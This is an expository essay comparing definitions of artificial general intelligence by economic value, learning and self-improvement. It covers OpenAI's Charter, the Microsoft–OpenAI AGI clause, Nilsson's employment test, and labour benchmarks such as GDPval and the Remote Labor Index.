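# Defining artificial general intelligence by economic value, by learning and by self-improvement

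## What a definition of AGI has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that would be competent at many kinds of task. A narrow AI program, by contrast, translates, plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins, and cannot apply what it has learned to anything else. Researchers have had the broader goal since they founded the field in the 1950s. Several of the largest technology companies now pursue it under the name AGI, but they don't agree on what would count as reaching it. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association IEEE, lists among the open disputes whether a general system must learn from as few examples as a person does, and whether the ability to replace paid workers is the right criterion.

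An invented case illustrates most of the disagreement. On Monday a law firm gives a language model a contract that two companies are disputing. By evening the model has found the weak clauses, searched the precedents and drafted an opinion. It has also revised the draft, because a partner pointed out that the firm reads one kind of indemnity more narrowly than the textbooks do. The work is at least as good as a good associate's. On Tuesday the firm opens a new session, and the model makes the same mistake about the indemnity. Real models have this limitation too. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 column in the newspaper Mint, explains that developers freeze a model before they release it, and that neither the documents people give it nor the preferences they ask it to remember become part of it.

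Suppose the same model does equally well at most other paid work. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this among rival definitions. The model qualifies if it works with enough autonomy, since the definition doesn't specify what a system must retain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, would have called such a model AGI years ago. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) reports that he and Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things for which nobody had directly trained them.

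Peter Voss, one of the people who first used the term, would say no. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), he treats the ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills as the mark of general intelligence, regardless of how much a system starts with. He also requires learning to be cumulative, which the law firm's model's is not. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole Internet first; it would have read far less than people have and would learn better. A perfect memory of Monday would give the model part of what Sutton wants, but it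 would not address Bach's objection.

All of these people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about the label.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud was writing about arms races. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that such systems need not be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

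The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with human breadth and beyond. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was shown Gubrud's paper only a few years later. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) instead names Goertzel, Legg and Voss together as the coiners. Goertzel's version seems safer, since he is one of the three and says he did not invent the term. Voss's chapter for the book, dated 22 August 2002, already uses "AGI" throughout, but still gives the book's title as "Real AI", with the new phrase in the subtitle.

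The word "general" alluded to the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but the allusion did not define AGI. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, lists several related meanings in use, including roughly human-like intelligence, intelligence not tied to any specific set of tasks, and the ability to generalise to contexts very unlike those a system has seen. Wang and Goertzel, in their introduction to a volume on the foundations of AGI, treated its precise definition as one of the questions for the field to study.

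The economic reading of AGI is as old as the term. Gubrud's definition, written five years before Legg suggested the term, included the replacement of human workers as well as the acquisition of knowledge. Musser's claim that business leaders co-opted the term and that its meaning has slipped is therefore fair about the group around Goertzel, who put learning and generalisation first, but less fair about the term itself.

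### What, against whom, and in whose judgement

A complete definition of AGI settles what to judge, against whom to measure it, and who gives the verdict.

An economic definition judges the paid work a system can do or the money it can earn. A learning-based definition judges how well a system acquires skills or knowledge that it did not have. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, the AGI researcher Pei Wang (2007) quotes an earlier statement by himself and Goertzel that a general system "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". The last three words make this a learning-based definition, because a system that cannot yet do a job qualifies if it could learn to do it. The self-improvement criterion requires that a system can, without human direction, raise its own abilities or build a more able successor. Voss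 included something close to this, a phase in which the system understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. *Nanotechnology and International Security* treats the same idea as a likely consequence of human-level AI, not as part of the definition.

The choice between work and learning matters most for a system that starts out knowing a great deal. Goertzel calls language models "closed-scope" because they can do an enormous range of tasks, but only the kinds that the Internet had examples of when developers trained them. He argues that people have open-ended intelligence, which is why today's Internet contains so many tasks that nobody could do a century ago. Agüera y Arcas thinks that training on language removes this limit. He says that a model has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word of arbitrary text, and that the range of things people can ask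 it to do then becomes open-ended. Goertzel was describing models of mid-2023, and later ones may have a wider scope or a more open one. To tell which, an evaluator needs to test them on tasks without precedent in the training data. Counting the jobs they do well will not settle the question, because most paid work has plenty of precedent.

Definitions of AGI differ in which humans they use for comparison. One entry in the collection of definitions requires a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses most human experts, counts only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and finds that one of Anthropic's newest models is "almost" there. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) requires a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan and carry out useful experiments.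 David Krueger, the head of the organisation Evitable, told Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that AGI will be able to do anything a human can, which is more than any individual human can do. Goertzel uses the separate term "human-capable AGI" for a system at least as good as people in every major aspect of human intelligence. He expects any such system to be far better than people in many of those aspects, so "human-level" would describe it badly.

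A definition of AGI need not use humans as its standard. Voss held that generality runs along a continuum from fixed responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning, and his own project aimed at roughly animal level. A machine that learned as broadly as a dog would interest him a good deal, but it would earn almost no money. Agüera y Arcas makes the related point that breadth and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many definitions, including OpenAI's, combine the two into one threshold, so a system can miss it by being too narrow or by performing at too low a level.

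Few definitions of AGI specify who should judge whether a system meets them. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an association of researchers in the field, points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Both lead companies with money at stake in the answer. A contract can make the judgment depend less on personal opinion. Press reports of December 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, which accountants could assess. Independent testers can also judge, but only after someone has chosen the test. Wang thinks that,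 without a consensus on how to measure intelligence, announcements that AGI has arrived are "only personal opinions". That describes the two September announcements well enough, but it goes too far where a speaker has named a definition and a test, since others can then check the claim.

### What it means that a model does not learn after training

Arguments about the law firm's model often go wrong over the word "learn", and the way to correct this is to look at how a language model works. The model is a mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model's weights determine what the function computes. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* describes them as the billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge.

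Training sets the weights. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. If θ stands for all the weights together and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the text, they are looking for the θ that makes this sum small:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

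The term after the logarithm is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss and a confident right one produces almost none. Further rounds of training, which reward helpful answers or correct solutions, also change θ. The developers then stop training and release the model.

From then on θ normally stays fixed, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the user has supplied. The model chooses a token, the software adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The context window is the limited text that the model can take into account at one time. A model can adapt a good deal to information in this window without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the context defines an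 invented word, the model can use it correctly in the next sentence. The partner's correction on Monday afternoon took effect in the same way, so it was lost when the session ended.

"The model does not learn after training" therefore means exactly that θ is the same after use as before. Given the same context, the model assigns the same probabilities as before, whatever anyone has told it in the meantime. This does not rule out adaptation within a session, or the developer collecting conversations and training a later version on them. According to Scienceline, ChatGPT does not update its core weights "directly" from what users type, which allows for such later training. The developer would then choose the material and the date, and the result would be a new set of weights.

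The firm can also work around this problem with external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context window. The harness saves and retrieves this material. It is the software around a model that passes it information, keeps its state and carries out its actions. On Monday the harness saves a line about the firm's reading of indemnities, and on Tuesday it puts that line into the new context. For this one rule, the result may be as good as if the model had remembered. But a note contains only what the system wrote down, helps only when the harness retrieves it at the right moment, and takes up space in the window every time. Notes may also fail to capture a feel for which arguments a particular judge will tolerate, which is the sort of knowledge people usually have in mind when they deny that such notes amount to learning.

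### From learning to recursive self-improvement

Learning is any change through data or experience that leaves a system able to do something it could not do before. A language model learns during training. Once its weights are frozen, it lacks continual learning, which means gaining and keeping new knowledge and skills from experience over time without losing old ones.

Mint's column describes a hypothetical model at a law firm that has continual learning, meaning that it adjusts its weights to every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a draft. Self-improvement means that a system raises its own abilities, or builds a more able successor, without human direction. The law firm's model would get better at law for years but could still lack self-improvement, because the lawyers would be choosing the material and marking the mistakes.

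A small experiment comes nearer to self-improvement. In June 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method by which a language model writes its own training notes and then updates its weights on them. According to Mint, a model with one billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70% of them. In a separate test, a larger model learned more from its own notes than from notes written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. People devised the procedure and picked the puzzles, so this is self-improvement only in a narrow sense. A higher puzzle score also does not establish recursive self-improvement, which would require each round of training to make the model better at improving itself.

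Gubrud described the strong form of self-improvement, in which machines work as engineers on their own successors and set off an "explosion of intelligence", but the definition does not require an explosion. The developers of AERA, a research system on Wang's list of AGI projects, claim recursive self-improvement for agents that start from a small amount of code and stay within limits set by their designers. If they are right, a system can meet the condition and still be far less capable than a frozen language model.

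## Definitions by economic value, and the contract that depended on one

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the wording back to an archived copy from March 2019 and found no change since.

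In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger, according to the Charter, might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The promise depends on the definition of AGI, because estimating that chance requires knowing what would count as success.

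### The Charter's definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes a program that a lawyer has to steer, even if it makes the lawyer five times as productive, and however much money the firm saves. The Charter gives no scale for autonomy, though. In the invented law firm, the model drafts an opinion alone and a partner reads it before it goes out, as they would an associate's. The definition doesn't settle whether the partner is operating a tool or managing a junior colleague, or who has to choose the goals. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists a definition of strong AI as "entirely autonomous", with no control or influence from human operators. "Highly" is a weaker requirement, which seems sensible, since few human employees would meet the stronger one.

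A system that only equalled people at every job would not meet the Charter's requirement to "outperform humans". The Charter does not specify which people the system must outperform, which for paralegal work could mean average paralegals, the best ones, or ones who use AI themselves. The Charter also does not say whether the system must be better in speed, cost or quality. A model might take four minutes and two dollars to write a legal opinion slightly worse than one that takes an associate two days. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, describes the economic family of definitions as requiring work at or above human level "and more cheaply". The Charter doesn't mention price, so a system that did excellent work could qualify however expensive it was.

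OpenAI's definition also compares a machine with the whole workforce, since no single person can do most paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a test of separate cognitive abilities, instead uses a well-educated individual as its standard and calls its subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A machine with the abilities of one gifted person, who could train as a lawyer or a nurse but has done neither, might meet that standard but would certainly not meet OpenAI's.

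Whether a model outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work depends on how work is measured. For example, an economy might have 100 workers, of whom 40 have desk jobs and earn 60% of all wages, while the other 60 do manual work. The desk workers are spread over 10 occupations and the manual workers over 30. A model that outperforms people in every desk job but no manual job then covers 60% of the work by wages, 40% by number of workers and 25% by number of occupations, so it qualifies as AGI only if work is measured by wages.

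Forecasters often use a tighter threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes one under which AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone has adopted it for them. Naming the year keeps the threshold fixed. When machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines do badly. If "economically valuable work" always means the work of the present day, the threshold becomes harder to reach as machines improve.

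Childminding counts as "economically valuable work" when a nursery pays for it, but arguably not when a parent does it at home. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, treats the focus on economic value as a choice of values, though one that is open in the definition. It also treats whether to include physical work as a choice of values. The Charter doesn't exempt physical work, so a language model without a robot can qualify only if desk work alone makes up "most" economically valuable work. That again depends on what counts towards the total.

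Because the Charter uses the plural "systems", a collection of programs might satisfy it even if none of them is general. One program could outperform radiologists, another could outperform translators, and a thousand others could cover the remaining occupations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explicitly allows for "a system, or collection of systems" in definitions of this kind. When OpenAI later explained its corporate structure, it used the singular, "a highly autonomous system", and the singular is closer to what most people mean by general intelligence.

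The Charter's definition does not mention learning. Gubrud's earlier definition combined acquiring knowledge with replacing human workers, and OpenAI kept only the second.

### Nilsson's employment test and the forecasting surveys

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for machines in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this passage. *Unsocial Intelligence* quotes the next sentence, in which Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

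Nilsson's measure is less demanding than the Charter's definition in one respect, because "acceptably" is a lower bar than "outperform". It also gives a running score, so it doesn't depend on a threshold for "most". But it covers a very wide range of work. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, prepared for a Stanford lecture, Nilsson (2008) picked 22 examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs and asked whether machines could do them. They include proofreader, paralegal and computer programmer, as well as roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide and small engine repairer. Today's language models can arguably do much of a proofreader's work, but they can't do any of a roofer's helper's.

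In the passage that Goertzel quotes, Nilsson also described how a machine should come to pass the test. He argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn, and be taught, to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than automating work one special-purpose system at a time. His 2008 slides list the educable approach under the heading of educating "educable" programs, with Alan Turing's idea of a "child programme" as an example. By then he presented it as one of several approaches and said that we would have to wait and see which succeeded.

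The test's pass mark counts only the jobs that machines can perform, so fifteen hundred separate programs could together pass it. The learning requirement comes from the argument around the test, and quoting the test alone leaves it out. Goertzel omits it when he summarizes the test as saying that once an AI makes humans obsolete in most of the practical things they do, we should regard it as having human-level general intelligence.

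Nilsson's standard, read with his argument for it, differs from OpenAI's in cases like the law firm's forgetful model. Under the Charter, the forgetting matters only if it makes the model's work worse than a human's. Nilsson wanted a machine that someone could train for a job, and a model that starts from scratch every morning is hard to train. An educable system could also learn an occupation that did not exist when its developers built it. The law firm's model might still meet his standard if notes in external memory could teach it a whole occupation, because he required that a machine be teachable but did not specify how it should store what it learns.

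Forecasting surveys used a standard close to the employment test. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers when to expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) put the same question to experts and to members of the public. The phrase "typical human" is odd for skilled work. A typical human cannot perform surgery at all, so the standard there is presumably a typical surgeon, but the definition doesn't include that qualification.

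*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares this definition with one it calls "economic task completion", which uses the Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". It describes the two as similar, except that high-level machine intelligence is measured by occupations and economic task completion by value. As the example of the 100 workers shows, a machine can therefore meet one definition and fail the other. The surveys also accept a machine that only equals people, whereas the Charter requires one that outperforms them.

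Even when everyone was given the same economic definition, the forecasts depended on who answered. Of the 170 people who responded to Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The conference group had a response rate of 64%, compared with 31% overall, and tended to give earlier dates.

Some related terms add requirements that the Charter's definition lacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including flexibly adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Like Nilsson's definition, this requires learning, but it leaves out physical jobs such as roofer's helper. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy or society at least as much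 as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Under this definition, abilities matter only through their effects, so a machine that could do every job would not count if nobody used it.

### Levels, and a test in dollars

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its employees a scale of progress with five levels. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described it from Bloomberg's report and the account of an OpenAI spokesperson:

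| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hold a conversation, as chatbots could at the time |
| 2 | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Take actions as an agent |
| 4 | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Do the work of an entire organisation |

OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. AGI does not appear on the scale. Goldman asked whether AGI would arrive at level 5, at level 4 with some great invention, or at a level 6 that OpenAI had not announced, and found no answer.

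The top level is economic in spirit and in some ways more demanding than the Charter's definition. An organisation's work includes dividing up tasks, tracking them for months and noticing when a plan has failed, and a system could outperform people at most individual tasks without being able to do that. But an organisation may do only one thing, so a system that ran an entire insurance company could reach level 5 and still be useless to a hospital. Goldman contrasts OpenAI's scale with one that Google DeepMind researchers had published the year before, which runs from "emerging" to "superhuman" and concerns how well a system performs over a wide range of tasks, not whether it can do the work of an organisation.

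Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test for AI systems in a July 2023 essay for *MIT Technology Review*. The system would receive $100,000 and instructions to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, though a person could still approve some steps and sign the papers. Suleyman called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and described it as a stage before AGI, so his test is not a definition of AGI.

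The test is attractive because a bank balance shows the result. But a tenfold return in a few months also takes luck and a gap in the market. If ten thousand copies of the same system tried it at once, they would compete for the same customers, and most would fail. Nearly all humans would fail too. Passing is informative because it shows that a system can pursue a long commercial project without much help, but the test covers only one kind of business.

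OpenAI's leaders have since turned to a goal less tied to economic value. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said in 2025 that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, they would "define what that means" when the time came, and preferred this to trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, when OpenAI's largest commercial agreement still depended on the term.

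### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause refers to the terms in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements that tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies never published the agreements in full, so the clause's history comes partly from their announcements and partly from reporters who saw documents or spoke to insiders.

On 22 July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing in it. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI said it needed to cover its costs without focusing on building a product. It therefore intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The phrase implies that the licence would stop at AGI, but OpenAI did not say in that passage who would decide when it had reached AGI.

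OpenAI later gave its nonprofit's board the task of determining when it had attained AGI, according to a company web page that VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. Such a system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The nonprofit controlled the company in which Microsoft had invested. On the published terms, OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that it had attained AGI, under a definition that left nearly everything open to interpretation.

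The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) explained the purpose of this arrangement to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its signatories were experts in law and governance, representatives of nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's founders had worried about a profit-seeking company owning so powerful a technology. When they took on investors in 2019, they capped the investors' profits and gave everything above the cap to the nonprofit. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The definition of AGI therefore determined what the nonprofit would own. The signatories opposed a planned restructuring partly because AGI would then belong by default to a new for-profit company and its investors.

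Lawyers disagreed about how well this would work. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was "unusual" for a board to decide such a question. He saw no legal obstacle but thought a "big dispute" was possible, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the interests of the controlling nonprofit. Suzy Fulton, who advises start-ups, cited as a safeguard that most of the directors were to have no equity in OpenAI. Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the whole discussion because she thought that arguing over who should judge AGI lent credibility to the claim that it was possible.

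The board's membership changed. It had six members when VentureBeat wrote about it, and later that month Altman lost his job and then got it back. Goldman lists eight directors in July 2024, of whom only Altman and Adam D'Angelo had been among the six. The Charter's wording stayed the same, but by then a largely different group of people would have decided whether AGI had been achieved.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a more concrete condition. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*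 describes this condition as an addition to wording close to the Charter's, so it probably supplemented the older definition. Neither company published the condition.

The link between the $100 billion and the early investors' maximum profits suggests that the sum was a guarantee to Microsoft as an investor. The reporting supports this reading but does not prove it. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's new technology at AGI. If AGI could not arrive until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were owed, OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights just by announcing AGI. Headlines treated the sum as OpenAI's measure of intelligence, but on this reading it makes no sense as a general definition of AGI.

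The condition was also harder to apply than a dollar figure suggests, because the reported wording concerns the ability to make profits. Judging that requires a forecast of prices, competition and costs, not just an audit of past profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. The same report quotes a source as saying that Microsoft would get all technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, and says that both companies were considering dropping the clause.

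Microsoft and OpenAI first rewrote the contract. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made, so it could no longer settle the matter alone. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or what definition they would apply. Microsoft would also no longer lose everything once AGI was reached, because its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI. Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel.

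The companies confirmed these terms on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but did not state the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would use the Charter's wording, the reported $100 billion or something else.

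Two months later, the companies dropped most of this arrangement. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and subject to a total cap. Microsoft published the same terms. The table compares what the companies made public at each stage.

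| | OpenAI's structure page, 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | No mention |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclude AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | No detail | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | No detail | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
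| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Commercial terms exclude AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |

The April announcement does not contain the term AGI, so it is an inference that the clause has ended. Willison qualified this inference with "As far as I can tell" and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The press report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* was more cautious, calling the new wording on payments "an apparent reference" to the clause. Mint stated as fact that the new deal had dropped the clause.

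The inference is sound for the money and the exclusivity, since neither can now depend on AGI. It is less certain for the research methods. The October terms let Microsoft keep its rights to those methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and the April announcement doesn't mention them. The companies may have removed that condition too, or it may remain in the unpublished text. Either way, little of the original arrangement is left, and a declaration of AGI no longer seems likely to move large sums between the two companies. Less money therefore depended on OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 than would have a year earlier.

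The day after the April announcement, opening arguments began in Oakland in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. As Mint describes the allegations, Musk claims that OpenAI's leaders strayed from the nonprofit mission he says he helped to fund. Mint wrote that OpenAI's interpretation of AGI was at the heart of these allegations, but a court could decide whether the leaders strayed from the mission without deciding what AGI is. The term matters to such a dispute mainly because the mission is about AGI, and because the founders thought that whoever owned AGI would have extraordinary power.

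### The case for defining AGI by work

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the strongest defence of economic definitions is that they concern the consequences most people care about. On this argument, AGI matters because of what it will do to work, so a definition based on work measures the right thing. A government that wants to prepare for mass unemployment needs to know which jobs machines can do, and tests of memory or reasoning do not measure that directly. *A Definition of AGI*, which does not define AGI economically, concedes that its scores do not directly predict automation and leaves economic measurement to others.

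Work also gives evaluators concrete results to assess. Employers judge contracts, repairs and translations every day by standards that were not designed for AI benchmarks. Goertzel contrasts Nilsson's test with Turing's because Nilsson did not care whether a machine could fool people into thinking it was human. Making typing errors and dodging questions can help a machine pass for a person, but they don't help it repair a small engine.

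The history of the AGI clause counts somewhat against this. When Microsoft and OpenAI needed an answer that would bind them both, the Charter's wording was apparently not enough, so they turned to a profit figure and then to a panel. But the two companies wanted opposite verdicts, and they would probably have fought over a learning-based definition too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies the difficulty more exactly. Economic definitions make a clear comparison with a human worker in an occupation, but they leave the boundaries of occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time unspecified. A definition could fix these by naming a list of occupations and a year, requiring work that the employer would accept from a qualified person, limiting the hours of supervision and setting a maximum price. It would be long and somewhat arbitrary, but two people who applied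 it separately to the same machine might agree.

Economic definitions also don't require any particular mechanism. A model with fixed weights and good notes, a model that updates its weights every night and a machine that works on principles not yet discovered can all qualify. *Unsocial Intelligence* recommends this kind of neutrality, in which a definition does not assume that human-like results need human-like processes. This is a clear advantage for questions about wages and employment, because a paralegal replaced by a machine loses her job whether or not the machine learns.

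A definition based on jobs is less useful to someone who wants to know how a machine will cope with work that nobody has done yet, because two machines that do the same jobs equally well may differ completely in what they could learn next. Nilsson addressed this by calling for systems that people could teach. OpenAI's definition has no such requirement, and a longer list of occupations would not supply one.

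## Whether economic value can be measured, and whether it measures intelligence

To apply the Charter's definition to a model, someone has to assemble a sample of paid work, give it to the model and find people who can judge the results. Two groups have done this on a large scale. OpenAI's test, GDPval, consists of single tasks that professionals wrote for it. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI, consists of whole projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. Both groups describe the work in their tests as economically valuable. In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74%, and the best on the RLI was 4%.

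### Single tasks and whole projects

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American gross domestic product. From each sector they took the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. Each task includes a request, a professional's finished work and, usually, some reference files. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a price list and look up the international standards the goods must meet.

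To score a model, experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which is the professional's. Each comparison takes them more than an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which they find the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Of the seven models in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. According to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had taken the lead by February 2026. Its score of 74% consisted of 60% outright wins and 14% ties.

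These scores are noisy. The experts agreed with one another in only 71% of cases, and when other experts re-rated the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. Such disagreement tends to pull every score towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak models and may lower those of strong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, runs its own version of the test and placed Anthropic's Fable 5 at the frontier in June. Its AI judge compares models only with one another, so the results don't show how they compare with professionals.

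In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from work that people had already sold. They bought samples from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the version that the professional delivered. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, all from photographs. It took the professional 60 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

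Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, reports that the evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
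| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Average price | $391 | $633 |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Best score in the original paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Scores on the RLI then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Fable 5 in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for the new model of that name. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, identifies two of the rival scores in Anthropic's table as 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The 41.3% is not quite as independent as the 15.8%, because Anthropic published it for its own model, whereas the makers of the test published the earlier score.

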